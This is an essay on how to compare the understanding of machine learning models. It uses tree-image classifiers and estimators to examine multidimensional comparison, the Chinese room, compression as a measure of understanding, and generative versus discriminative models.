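Newton's advance over Kepler isn't only a matter of accuracy either. According to Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far away as the Earth, so its year lasts √(1.524³) = 1.88 of ours. For Kepler, this was a separate regularity. For Newton, it follows from the force, most simply for a circular orbit around a Sun of mass M. The pull GM/r² must equal the acceleration 4π²r/T² that keeps the planet on its circle, which gives

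```
T² = (4π²/GM) · r³
```

The equation also shows how Kepler's constant depends on the Sun's mass. If the Sun had four times its mass, a planet at the same distance would complete its orbit in half the time, and nobody could work that out from Kepler's laws alone. So a deeper account leaves fewer facts to accept separately and lets us answer questions that a shallower one does not. A sufficiently good set of tables could match Newton's predictions for centuries without providing either advantage.

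A lookup table of tree pictures is at Brahe's stage. The toy rule is roughly at Kepler's, since it describes a regularity of shape compactly but doesn't explain why trees have that shape. The estimator did not discover the rule, so it is more like an assistant who learned from a book that orbits are ellipses and now works out the size, shape and tilt of each new comet's orbit. This work is skilled and useful, but the assistant may have no idea why orbits are ellipses. To reach Newton's stage, a model would have to derive the forks from what happens in buds and shoots. The simulator that produced the training data for Lee and colleagues includes some of this, such as competition for light, but their networks may not have learned it.

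A theory can also be closer to the truth but predict less well. A sixteenth-century astronomer who put the Earth at the centre, as Ptolemy did, might have found her theory easier to use than a follower of Copernicus found his, and got better predictions from it. Baumberger reports that Daniel Wilkenfeld finds it implausible that she understood the planets better than the Copernican did, while de Regt and Victor Gijsbers are prepared to accept it. Baumberger suggests comparing the two at a moment when both theories are equally usable and successful, and thinks that the Copernican then clearly understands more. That seems right, but it does not settle who understood more before that moment, when the Ptolemaic theory was easier to use and predicted better.

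### When neither system is ahead

The tree models have the same problem. Suppose the classifier can tell an oak from an ash but provides no branch angles. Suppose also that the estimator has a better generator than the toy one and returns accurate parameters for almost any branching shape, including a staghorn coral, but can't tell an oak from an ash, or either from the coral.

One cautious rule is that A understands more than B if A does at least as well on every dimension and better on some. This ranks certain pairs without further assumptions. Of two estimators with the same generator, the one with smaller errors on every picture is ahead, and a system that combines the species classifier with the estimator is ahead of either alone. But the rule gives no verdict on the classifier against the estimator. For that, somebody has to weight the dimensions. Suppose the classifier scores 0.9 for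 species and 0.2 for shape, and the estimator scores 0.5 for species, because it can only guess between oak and ash, and 0.8 for shape. If species gets a weight of w and shape gets 1 − w, the classifier wins when

```
0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)  >  0.5w + 0.8(1 − w)
```

which means when w is above 0.6. Nothing about trees determines whether w should be 0.5 or 0.7. The scores also conceal an earlier choice, since there is no natural exchange rate between a percentage of correct species names and an error in degrees.

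Baumberger accepts that usually no one can specify such weights exactly and for all contexts. A model's fidelity may matter more than how well the scientist grasps it when projecting a region's climate, while grasp may matter more in a classroom. A reviewer objected that the account therefore doesn't settle many cases where each agent is better at something. Baumberger replies that people can use some of their intuitive judgements to set the weights in a context and others to test the result, much as modellers split a data set. This might work for students, because teachers have many firm judgements about them. It is less promising for the tree models, because the firmest judgements concern pairs that differ in a single respect, and the classifier and estimator differ in several.

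Accounts with fewer dimensions have the same difficulty. Kelp uses breadth and depth, and Freeborn uses compression and the range of changes under which predictions still hold. Lawrence and colleagues describe Finnur Dellsén's proposal that understanding depends on how accurately and how comprehensively a model represents dependence relations, and they note that increasing one can reduce the other. The difficulty is worse for longer lists, such as the five conditions for ideal understanding in Hubert and Malfatti's *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2022): representational accuracy, intelligibility, truth, reasonable endorsement and fitting. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each of five independent criteria, one of them would lead on all five in only one case in sixteen, compared with one in two if there were only two criteria.

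When comparing how much two models understand, it often helps to specify a target and a purpose. A city that wants to know which species grow in its parks doesn't need branch angles, so the classifier is plainly ahead for that purpose. An animation studio that wants to redraw the same trees would rank the estimator higher. If the target is trees, fitting the coral counts against the estimator because it shows that the estimator misses what is special about them, but if the target is branching shapes in general, fitting the coral is an achievement because one account covers more cases.

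If the target is narrow enough, it is even possible to define a scale of understanding. *Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2025) defines five levels for understanding an algorithm, such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. At the first level, a system gets small cases right, such as 24 and 15. At the second it also shows its steps, and at the third it writes out a general procedure. At the fourth it explains the method or finds an example with a given property, such as the number below 55 that makes the method take longest when paired with 55 (34). At the fifth it reasons about changes to the algorithm or its inputs. Reid and Vempala note that a hard-coded script could achieve the first three levels. They also split the top two into mathematical reasoning and explanation in words, and they expected language models to show a gap between these.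 So even on this scale, two systems can tie at the lower levels and have no clear order at the top.

Some purposes need several abilities. Pruning a tree, for example, requires knowing both how its branches run and what species it is, because most conifers don't regrow from old bare wood. One could compare the models by results, such as how many trees recover from the cuts each model leads people to make. But this would rank the models by usefulness for pruning, and a large enough lookup table might come first. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, separate competence, a property of behaviour, from understanding, a property of how a mind is organised. A purpose lets us rank systems by understanding only if it settles which dimensions matter and, when no system leads on all of them, how much weight each one gets. Without a stated purpose, the claim that the estimator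 understands trees more than the classifier leaves both the dimensions and their weights unspecified.

### Whether such systems understand anything

All of this assumes that there is some understanding to compare. The best-known argument against that assumption is John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. He receives slips of paper with Chinese writing and looks up what to write in reply, and people outside take his answers for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, since it too only follows rules for handling symbols. If he is right, the estimator has no understanding of trees, because it turns pixel values into three numbers and nothing inside it connects the pixels or the numbers with trees.

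A common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the system of man, book and room does. Freeborn treats this as a choice of agent, like the choice between a network and a network with its generator. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole book and work outdoors. He would then be the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that the memorised program could be a second system in the same head, and no agreed test settles the dispute. The reply is also awkward for the tree models, because enlarging the agent to include the generator brings in the programmer's rule, and enlarging it again brings in the programmer, who certainly understands something about trees.

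Ned Block's 1981 argument is narrower than Searle's, which, if it succeeds, covers every program, however it works inside. Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply for every course a conversation of limited length could take, and finds its next reply by looking up the conversation so far. With only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need at least 1,000^20 = 10^60 entries, so nobody will build it. But the machine would converse as well as a person, and Block concludes that its only intelligence is that of the people who filled in the table. Sceptics about language models call them "blockheads" after this machine. The argument shows at most that good outputs are not sufficient for understanding. It leaves open whether a machine that works differently inside could understand, and Freeborn's second condition already excludes a stored table.

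Another objection comes from the view that grasping is a conscious experience, such as the one a person has when a proof suddenly makes sense. Kelp's man would presumably have this experience when he translated his four sentences and saw how they fit together. On this view, a network without experience grasps nothing, however good its model. But people often feel sure that they understand something when they don't, so the feeling is not sufficient for understanding, and its strength is a poor measure of how much they understand. Some understanding also seems to involve little conscious thought. Freeborn mentions chess grandmasters, who rely on patterns that they can't fully put into words, and honeybees, whose colony combines the directions from several dances although no single bee could do the trigonometry.

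A defender of the conscious view can grant all this and still insist that understanding requires consciousness, with other things determining its degree. Freeborn's account doesn't refute that position, because it proposes a precise use of the word and doesn't claim to analyse the ordinary one. If only conscious minds understand, and neither model is conscious, then "the estimator understands trees more than the classifier" is false, since neither understands trees at all. It can still be true that one network contains more information about branch angles than another, that its answers hold up under more changes to the picture, or that a shorter set of rules produces those answers. Each of these claims can be tested without assuming that either network has a mind. The restriction does rule out saying that a model accepts its theory or has reasons for it, but the case for saying so was already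 weak.

We can also still compare how much people understand when they use the models. Baumberger allows the agent to be a scientist together with a computer. An arborist with the estimator could learn a lot about the form of a crown if she knows what the three numbers stand for and tries different values. With a species classifier instead, she may be able to infer facts about wood, growth and disease from the label "ash", none of which the angles contain. How much she learns from either depends largely on what she already knows about trees.

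## Compression as a measure of understanding

Compression is an attractive candidate for P, the property that would make one system understand more than another, because we can measure it in bits without deciding whether a network has a mind. It also rules out the lookup table, because a table of 10,000 pictures takes up as much space as the pictures do and so compresses nothing, however many correct answers it gives.

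### The claim and its variants

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin stated the strongest version of this idea in 2006: "comprehension is compression!" Queloz and Beckmann, who quote him in *Why We Care About Understanding*, find the same idea in much of computer science. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended it with the example of a detective story. A model that predicts text well enough should be able to predict the murderer's name when the detective reveals it. To do that, it needs some grasp of the clues, lies and motives, because the same guess won't work for every story.

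Daniel Dennett's 1991 account of "real patterns" is more cautious. Freeborn, who adopts it, counts a pattern in some data as real if a finite procedure describes the data more briefly than listing them would and supports predictions that are clearly better than chance. The toy tree easily meets both conditions, since one rule and three numbers replace 4,092 coordinates, and someone who has seen only the left half of the drawing can use them to predict the right half. But these conditions are about the pattern, and something could exploit a real pattern without understanding much.

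Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in 2018 that a person understands something to the extent that she can produce useful information about it from a small store. Lawrence and colleagues explain that if two people have memorised the same amount, the one who can generate more from it understands more, and if they can generate the same amount, the one who had to memorise less does. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 stores 144 products, while another who stores a method can also multiply 13 by 17. Wilkenfeld requires the information to be useful in order to exclude compressions that nobody has any use for, but how much someone understands then depends partly on usefulness, which we can't measure in bits.

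### Why good prediction gives short codes

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a model that gives every possible picture a probability. The sender wants to give each picture a string of bits so that messages are short on average. If the receiver is to know where one string ends and the next begins, no string may be the start of another. Using the string 0 for one picture therefore uses up half of all possible strings, and in general a string of ℓ bits uses up a share of 2^−ℓ. The shares can't add up to more than 1, and the average message is shortest when each picture x gets a share equal to its probability:

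```
2^−ℓ = P(x),   so   ℓ = −log₂ P(x)
```

A picture with a probability of 1/8 gets 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gets 10.

Nobody can list all possible photographs, but arithmetic coding reaches almost the same length by encoding a picture pixel by pixel. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. If the model gives the first pixel a 90 per cent chance of being white, the sender keeps the lower nine tenths of the interval when the pixel is white and the upper tenth when it is black. The next pixel divides what remains in the same way. At the end, the width of the interval is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual pixel values, which is P(x), and any number inside the interval identifies the picture. The sender can write one such number using at most two bits more than −log₂ P(x). The receiver recovers the picture by running the same model and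 retracing the steps.

With this model, each white pixel takes 0.15 bits and each black one 3.3. If nine pixels in ten really are white, the average is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that expects black and white equally often. A model that also accounts for the tendency of dark lines to continue in the same direction would need even fewer bits along a branch. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that ordinary language model training minimises the same total, −log₂ P. So training a network to predict the next word also trains it to compress text.

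If the receiver doesn't have the model yet, the sender has to transmit that too. The description length of the data D is then the length of the model M plus the length of the data given the model, and M compresses D if

```
L(M) + L(D|M)  <  L(D)
```

where L(D) is the length of the data without a model. The value of L(M) depends somewhat on the programming language, and no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given set of data. A count like this can therefore show that a pattern exists, but usually not that a shorter description doesn't.

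### Ten thousand pictures of trees

An invented collection contains 10,000 greyscale photographs of trees, each 256 by 256 pixels with 8 bits per pixel. Each picture therefore takes 524,288 bits, and the whole collection about 5.24 billion. A programmer has written a much better generator than the toy rule. It is 400,000 bits (50 kilobytes) long and draws each tree from 192 bits of parameters. The drawing still differs from the photograph in its bark, its background and the noise from the camera's sensor. Recording these differences, called the residual, takes another 100,000 bits per picture.

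```
generator                                 400,000
parameters   10,000 × 192     =         1,920,000
residuals    10,000 × 100,000 =     1,000,000,000
total                               1,002,320,000
```

The total is less than a fifth of the raw size. Suppose a general-purpose image codec, a program that shrinks ordinary image files, needs only 90,000 bits per picture. Its total is 900 million bits plus a few kilobytes for the program, which is about 10 per cent smaller. The codec has no information about branching. It uses regularities such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and it would also work on photographs of harbours. If a shorter description meant more understanding, the codec would understand these trees better than the generator does.

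The residuals make up 99.8 per cent of the generator's total, so the comparison mostly measures how well each program handles bark and sky. If the programmer borrowed a better method for coding noise and reduced the residual to 89,000 bits, the generator would win with a total of 892 million bits, even though its branching rules were unchanged.

The labels and the parameters contribute surprisingly little. Suppose the sender and receiver already share an ideal code, one based on the true probabilities of such pictures, and someone tells the receiver the species c for free. Since P(x) is at least P(c) · P(x|c), the saving is limited:

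```
log₂ P(x|c) − log₂ P(x)  ≤  −log₂ P(c)
```

With 1,024 equally common species, the species label saves at most 10 bits per picture on average. By the same argument, 192 bits of parameters save at most 192 bits. The estimator's output therefore saves less than 200 bits more than the label, in a message of perhaps 90,000 bits.

Although the generator would draw a useless tree with the wrong parameters, a coder that has the generator but not the parameters could in principle try all 2^192 settings and weight them equally. The right setting would then contribute 2^−192 of its probability to the total, so the code would be at most 192 bits longer than if the parameters were known. No computer could carry out this search, but the bound still holds. The large saving over raw pixels, about 424,000 bits per picture, therefore comes from the shared generator and the code for the residuals. *DeepTree*'s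 storage figures follow the same pattern, with one large shared network and 52 bytes for each tree.

The sum doesn't include the estimator network, because the receiver needs only the generator, the parameters and the residuals to rebuild the photographs. A search that took a thousand years to find the same parameters would give the same total. So description length reflects the quality of the generator, which the programmer wrote, but not what the trained network achieves, which is finding good parameters quickly.

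A defender of the compression thesis could reply that understanding trees doesn't require remembering sensor noise, so we should leave out the residuals. This turns the task into lossy compression, which permanently discards some information. Conklin explains in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that what to discard depends on the receiver and the goal. An MP3 leaves out frequencies that people can't hear, so an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the whistle. Without residuals, the generator's total falls to 2.3 million bits, far fewer than the codec could achieve. But the species labels need only 100,000 bits for the whole collection. Preferring the parameters requires deciding that losing the shape is worse than losing the species, and an animation studio and a parks department would weigh those losses differently.

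The count is much less favourable when M is a large trained network. Delétang and colleagues combined language models with arithmetic coding and tested them on a gigabyte each of text, speech and small greyscale patches of photographs. Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, shrank the patches to 43.4 per cent of their size, while the image format PNG shrank them to 58.5 per cent. These figures leave out the size of the language model. Compressing the gigabyte of patches with another model, Llama 2 7B, took more than 14 gigabytes once its 7 billion weights were included at two bytes each. A tree generator of that size would not save space overall until the collection had more than 200,000 photographs, even if it left no residuals.

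Another way of counting avoids this. The sender and receiver can both start with the same untrained network and train it on the pictures as they go, so that the message contains the short training program and no weights. Delétang and colleagues note that this suits very large networks better but requires running the whole training process at both ends. The same network can therefore fail to compress a collection under one method and succeed under the other.

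### Short descriptions that explain little

The zip program is the standard counterexample to the idea that compression shows understanding. It can reduce a botany textbook to perhaps a third of its size, but nobody thinks it has learned any botany. It shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier copies and giving common symbols shorter codes.

Queloz and Beckmann add the example of a stenographer who copies Brahe's tables in shorthand. The copy is much shorter than the original but contains no more information about where Venus will be next month. Kepler also shortened the tables, and his version does give Venus's position next month. If understanding simply is compression, these are achievements of the same kind and can be compared only by length. With a clever enough shorthand and noisy enough observations, the stenographer's book might be shorter than Kepler's.

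Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a case from Paul Humphreys in which extra brevity makes reasoning harder. Logicians usually use separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that the single symbol ↑ is enough, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. The two-part sum handles this case well, since L(M) shrinks while L(D|M) grows. Queloz and Beckmann also observe that Sheffer's result is a real insight if the target is logic itself rather than everyday reasoning.

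Other descriptions are short but hard to consult. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, a post on an online forum, asks why zipping a neural network's weights doesn't count as understanding the network. (In practice, zipping doesn't even compress the weights much. When Delétang and colleagues tried it on a network with 38 million weights, the file only shrank to about 90 per cent of its original size.) The post proposes adding a condition, local decodability. A person who understands something can answer a question about one part without going through everything she knows, so a compressed description should also let us answer such a question by reading only a little of it.

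The toy rule meets this condition. To find a particular twig, we only need the nine left or right turns that lead to it. Nine left turns, for example, add up to 225 degrees, so the twig at the end of them points downwards and back towards the trunk. We can find its position by adding up the ten segments on the path, without drawing the other 1,013. With a zip file of the coordinates, we would normally have to unpack everything up to that twig's entry.

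Local decodability can't be sufficient for understanding, because a lookup table has it perfectly. Requiring compression as well doesn't exclude zip. According to one reply to the post, a small change to zip's method would allow efficient reading of single parts. That change would give the program hardly any insight. The condition is also too strict. Lawrence and colleagues describe Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which applies to processes whose outcome nobody can find without simulating every step. If buds compete for light, the position of one twig may depend on the whole history of the crown. A botanist who knew the exact rules of that competition would understand it very well but would still have to run the simulation to locate the twig.

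Accidental regularities are a more serious problem, because here the two-part sum itself favours the wrong thing. Suppose the photographer's name appears in the corner of all 10,000 pictures, and that a coder without any information about it spends 500 bits on those pixels each time. Storing the name once in the model saves about 5 million bits. The parameters of the trees could save at most 1.92 million, given an ideal code. A learner that minimises description length will therefore gain more from the name than from every angle and ratio in the collection. On another photographer's pictures the name will save nothing. (A classifier could also use it as a shortcut, if this photographer mostly took pictures of oaks.)

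Queloz and Beckmann distinguish what a learner needs to minimise from what it can measure:

```
needed:       L(future data | M)  +  λ · L(M)
measurable:   L(past data | M)    +  λ · L(M)
```

Here λ is the weight on keeping the model simple. They suggest that a larger λ helps to close the gap, since it penalises a model that fits the quirks of past data. This helps with complicated quirks, such as a long list of exceptions, but offers little protection against simple accidental cues. The photographer's name, for example, takes only 500 bits to store, so even with λ at 1,000 the penalty would be 500,000, against a saving of 5 million.

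### Compression as a by-product

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression and understanding are closely connected but not the same. On their view, someone understands a domain if she has a mental model that preserves the relations between its parts well enough to predict how it behaves. Such a model also makes compression possible, because she doesn't have to store what the model already predicts. They call compression the "shadow" of the model. This explains why compression and understanding so often occur together, and why a short description is poor evidence of understanding by itself.

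They don't simply dismiss the zip program. It has expectations of a sort, and Delétang and colleagues show how to read them off. Compress the text so far, then compress it again with one more symbol added, and compare the lengths ℓ:

```
P(next symbol)  =  2^( ℓ(text so far) − ℓ(text so far + symbol) )
```

If adding an "e" makes the compressed file one bit longer, then the compressor implicitly assigned "e" a probability of one half. Sampling from such probabilities lets even a zip program generate text, though the result is noisy. The structure the program uses is real, but it consists of repeated strings rather than facts about botany. Similarly, the stenographer has found structure in Brahe's notation. Compression is "promiscuous", in Queloz and Beckmann's word, because very different structures can shorten the same data, so we have to ask which structure a given compression exploits.

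Two changes to Brahe's tables would show how the shorthand differs from Kepler's ellipses. If someone rewrote the tables in another notation, the shorthand would stop working, but the ellipses would save as much space as before. If someone added twenty more years of observations, the shorthand book would grow in proportion, but describing the orbit of Mars would still take the same few numbers, plus a little space for the error in each new observation.

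This also suggests a fairer version of the tree count. The codec did better because the data were photographs, so the comparison mostly measured how well each method encoded noise. If the target is the shape of trees, the data should be shapes, such as lists of branch positions. For the toy tree, 4,092 coordinates of 16 bits each come to 65,472 bits, while the angle, ratio and depth take about 17 bits plus a short rule, and an image codec has no particular advantage. I think this is the best case for description length as a measure of understanding. It works reasonably well once somebody has chosen the target and described the data in terms that suit it. But choosing to list branches already takes some understanding of trees, and the total leaves that out, as it still does the estimator.

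Queloz and Beckmann return to compression when they define degrees of understanding. For them, deeper understanding means a model that is more compressed, more accurate and applicable to a wider range of data. So they still measure the model's depth partly by compression, which is only an indirect sign of it. That may be acceptable when two models exploit the same structure, like two generators for branching shapes. Comparing a codec with a generator, or a species classifier with an estimator, has the same problem as before.

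### Short enough to teach

A model can predict well without being short, but human understanding tends towards a few principles that fit on a page. Queloz and Beckmann think the reasons are largely social. We constantly need to know whom to trust and learn from, and watching people's whole record of success takes too long, so we ask a doctor or a mechanic to explain the principle behind something or to say what would happen in an unusual case. Experts therefore need understanding they can display quickly, and teachers need understanding they can pass on through speech and writing, which carry very little information per hour. Limited memory also favours short models, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that memory alone would only rule out overwhelmingly complex models and wouldn't explain the preference for elegant ones.

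In their formula, these pressures raise λ. Suppose a textbook version of the tree generator has 40,000 bits instead of 400,000 but leaves 50 more bits of residual in each picture. Over the 10,000 photographs, it saves 360,000 bits in the model but adds 500,000 in the data. The longer generator is therefore better when λ is 1, but the textbook version is better once λ exceeds about 1.4. These pressures don't apply to a network that nobody expects to teach, and Queloz and Beckmann expect such a network to end up with what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate but too complex to communicate.

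This is a plausible story about why we like short theories, but Queloz and Beckmann offer no experiment to support it, and other explanations are possible. They note that short models often generalise better, so a scientist working alone with no students would also have a reason to look for them. Some skills also pass from one person to another without any principles. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex can't fully say how they do it, and apprentices learn it through practice and correction. Queloz and Beckmann describe such skills as tacit understanding and reply that there is less pressure to state principles in these cases, which makes their claim harder to test.

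Their account does raise a good question about the tree models. The estimator returns a branching angle of 25 degrees and a ratio of 0.7, and anyone can read those numbers. An autoencoder might instead learn a code like this:

```
u = angle + 100 × ratio  =   95
v = angle − 100 × ratio  =  −45
```

The autoencoder's u and v contain the same information as the estimator's angle and ratio, because (u + v)/2 is 25 and (u − v)/200 is 0.7. A decoder can redraw the tree from either pair, and the descriptions differ in length only by the few bits needed to state the conversion. If the estimator seems to understand trees better than this autoencoder, it is probably because we can follow its output. The programmer chose angles and ratios because people can measure them with a protractor and a ruler.

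Legible parameters can take slightly fewer bits to encode. If angle and ratio vary independently from tree to tree, u and v usually won't, so a program that codes u and v separately will waste space. A code whose numbers match independently varying features of trees captures something that the mixed code leaves implicit. But legible parameters don't always have this advantage, since the features that vary independently may have no names, and some named features, such as height and trunk thickness, vary together.

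Legible parameters, then, mostly make the estimator's output easier for people to read, which has practical value. An arborist can hold a protractor to the photograph and see that the true angle is closer to 40 degrees, while she probably wouldn't notice an error in an unreadable code u. The parameters help her understand the tree and decide whether to trust the estimator, but they don't show that the estimator understands the tree better than a network that uses an unreadable code.

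### Compression in large language models

If compression tracks understanding, models that compress better should perform better on demanding tasks. Two recent studies looked at this in language models and got apparently conflicting results. Both examined how much information a model's intermediate values retain, and neither computed L(M) + L(D|M).

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with people, using classic psychological experiments on categories. The data cover 1,049 items, such as "chair" or "robin", in 34 categories, along with people's ratings of how typical each item is. The researchers took the list of numbers by which a model represents each word and grouped nearby words into as many clusters as there were human categories. The clusters matched the human categories clearly better than chance. At each model's best layer,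 the average agreement was about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (For the input layer alone, the main text gives an average of about 0.45, but the detailed results in an appendix are much lower, with no score above 0.29.)

The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and the researchers checked whether "robin" was also closer than "penguin" to "bird" in the models. For most of the large text-generating models, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.2 at the input layer. Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored between 0.35 and 0.44. Word2Vec can't answer a question or write a sentence, so this test evidently measures something narrower than understanding.

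Shani and colleagues measured compression by adding two quantities: the number of bits needed to identify an item's cluster, and the average squared distance of items from the centre of their cluster. The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that are richer and more flexible. I doubt that the comparison can show this. The clustering method works by making those squared distances small, but people didn't form categories such as "furniture" for that purpose, so the human categories were almost bound to look inefficient.

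Shani and colleagues' other result bears more directly on the thesis. Among 13 models trained to follow instructions, the compression score did not correlate significantly with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). The model with the worst compression score, Gemma 2 9B, had the best MMLU result. But with 13 models, only a correlation of about 0.55 or stronger would count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

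Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, found such a correlation with a different measure. They fed 10,000 samples of web text to each model and estimated how much information its intermediate values Z carry about the preceding text X and about the text Y that follows. Their score is the ratio

```
optimality  =  I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)
```

where I stands for shared information. A model that keeps only what helps to predict the following text gets a score near 1, and one that also keeps useless detail scores lower. During the training of OLMo2 7B, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions, both quantities first rose. Then the information about the preceding text fell while the information about the following text held steady, so the model moved towards the ideal ratio. A version with only 1 billion weights went through the first phase but later drifted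 slowly away from the ideal.

Across 47 models, optimality correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52). The amount of information about the following text did not (r = 0.08), so discarding irrelevant detail seems to matter. This evidence for a link between compression and competence is stronger than the evidence against it from the study of 13 models. But the 47 models come from only six families, which differ in their training data and much else, so the correlation doesn't show that better compression causes better performance.

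The studies don't really contradict each other, because one measures the grouping of isolated nouns and the other measures what models retain from running text. The later study also found no link between optimality and scores on a benchmark for following precise instructions (r = 0.07). The amount of information models carry about which of two answers people prefer predicted average performance better than optimality did (r = 0.76). Conklin and colleagues infer that performance depends on which information survives compression as well as on how efficiently the model compresses, and a count of bits alone can't identify which information survives.

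## Whether a generator contains more than a classifier

The estimator in the tree example comes with a generator and the classifier doesn't, which looks like a good reason to rank the estimator higher. Nearly everyone who can draw a convincing oak can recognise one, but many people who recognise oaks can't draw them. If models are like people in this respect, the ability to generate trees may be the property P that the argument needs.

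### Two things a model can learn

A discriminative model, such as an ordinary classifier, learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. A generative model learns how probable the images themselves are. It may learn p(x), which ignores labels, or p(x|y), the probability of an image x among images with the label y.

The tree-drawing program becomes a generative model once someone assigns a probability to each setting. It has 108,000 settings, 9,000 for each depth. If all are equally likely, the probability of a drawing is the number of settings that produce it divided by 108,000. A depth of 1 gives a bare trunk whatever the angle and ratio, so the bare trunk has a probability of 9,000/108,000, or one in twelve. Anything the program can't draw, such as a fir, has a probability of zero.

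Bayes' rule turns a generative model with labels into a classifier:

```
p(y|x)  =  p(x|y) · p(y)  /  Σ p(x|y′) · p(y′)
```

Here p(y) is how common the label y is, and the sum runs over all the labels y′. Suppose a generative model assigns a certain picture three times as high a probability among oaks as among ashes. In a park with equal numbers of each, the probability that the picture shows an oak is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. In a park with four ashes to every oak, it is 3/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.43, so ash is the better guess.

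If we know how common the labels are, we can derive p(y|x) from p(x|y), but the reverse takes more information. Bayes' rule gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) · p(x)/p(y), and a discriminative model supplies only p(y|x). Suppose one town cuts every oak back to its trunk each winter and another never prunes. A classifier could name every oak in both towns correctly and still contain no information about how common each shape is.

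This favours only generative models that also cover the alternatives. The tree program supplies only p(x|tree), and applying Bayes' rule to a photograph also requires the photograph's probability among pictures without trees. A model that learned p(x) from unlabelled photographs of oaks and ashes would have no labels to return.

### Ruffini's equivalence argument

Ruffini nevertheless argues that generating functions and class functions are algorithmically equivalent. In his main example, the generating function g draws hands from parameters θ such as rotation and shape, and the class function f returns 1 for exactly the images of hands. The images are digital, so there are only finitely many of them, and each function is enough to construct the other:

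1. To get f from g, take the image x and try every θ with every background. Return 1 if any of the results equals x, and 0 otherwise. (A cheaper version keeps one background and accepts x if some result comes close enough to it.)
2. To get g from f, apply f to every possible image and list the ones that receive a 1. A position in the list now picks out an image, so it can serve as the parameter.

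Each search takes only a few lines of code, so the shortest program for f and the shortest program for g have almost the same length. The two towns don't contradict this argument, because Ruffini's functions determine only which images count as hands, not how often each image occurs.

The first construction is practical for the toy generator. A computer that makes 1,000 drawings a second would get through all 108,000 settings in under two minutes. No computer could try every setting of a generator with 192 bits of parameters, but the estimator can replace the search. It proposes one θ, the generator draws it, and a program compares the result with the picture. The system can then reject a fir, because the redrawn picture won't match. But it recognises only pictures that the generator can draw, which may include some river deltas and leave out most real trees. The comparison also has to allow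 some mismatch, because even a small error in the estimated angle can shift the whole redrawn figure.

The second construction is hopeless in practice. For photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, like those in the compression example, there are 2^524,288 possible images, or about 10^157,826. Even for black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels, there are 2^64 possibilities, and checking a billion of them every second would take almost 600 years.

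If someone did complete the search, the result would be a lookup table, which Ruffini describes as mapping integers to images in some order. Neighbouring entries need not have anything in common, whereas changing the toy generator's angle from 25 to 26 degrees gives a slightly wider version of the same tree.

A system can contain information without making it available, as a combination lock does. Its mechanism fixes the combination, and anyone who tries every setting will find it, but an owner who has forgotten the number can't read it off the lock. Ruffini's equivalence concerns information in this sense, since the length of a program doesn't depend on how long it takes to run. The equivalence doesn't settle whether a system that can recognise trees can also draw one in a practical amount of time.

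The second construction also needs a perfect class function, which no trained classifier is. Ruffini points out that a random change to a hand image nearly always gives an image outside the set, so a perfect network would switch its output to 0. People who train classifiers usually want the output to stay the same, because a slightly noisy photograph of a hand still shows a hand. Trained classifiers also give confident labels to pictures that don't justify them. Ruta, Mio and Damiani (2024), in *Leonardo vindicated*, drew fractals and gave them to GoogLeNet, an image classifier they had retrained on 345 categories of everyday things. One fractal consisted of rectangles ten times as wide as they were high. The network labelled it "roller coaster" with a probability of 99.91 per cent.

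Even rare errors like this would fill the list with nonsense. If a good code needs about 90,000 bits for a photograph of a tree, there are roughly 2^90,000, or 10^27,000, typical photographs of trees. A tree classifier that wrongly accepted one random image in 10^100 would add about 10^157,726 nonsense images, so an entry picked at random from the list would almost certainly not show a tree.

### Searching with a classifier's score

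A more practical search starts with a generator that somebody has already written and uses the classifier only to choose its parameters. Ruta and colleagues did this with a version of the Pythagoras tree, in which a rectangle sprouts two smaller copies of itself, each copy sprouts two more, and so on for up to 25 levels. Their generator has four parameters:

- e, the height of each rectangle divided by its width
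- b, the width of the thicker branch at a fork divided by that of the thinner one
- α, the angle between the two branches
- ν, the sum of the squared widths of the two branches divided by the squared width of their parent

Setting ν to 1 enforces the rule from Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks that the branches above a fork are together as thick as the branch below it. The program assigns the thicker branch to a random side and colours the tree from black at the base to green at the tips.

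Ruta and colleagues scored 99 trees with GoogLeNet, then drew 625 more, five for each of 125 combinations of e, b and α, and scored those with three networks. After further tuning, they arrived at e = 3.15, b = 1.62, α = 67 degrees and ν = 1. The networks recognised these drawings as trees with an accuracy above 99 per cent. The researchers note that 1.62 is very close to the golden ratio, but leave open whether this is a coincidence.

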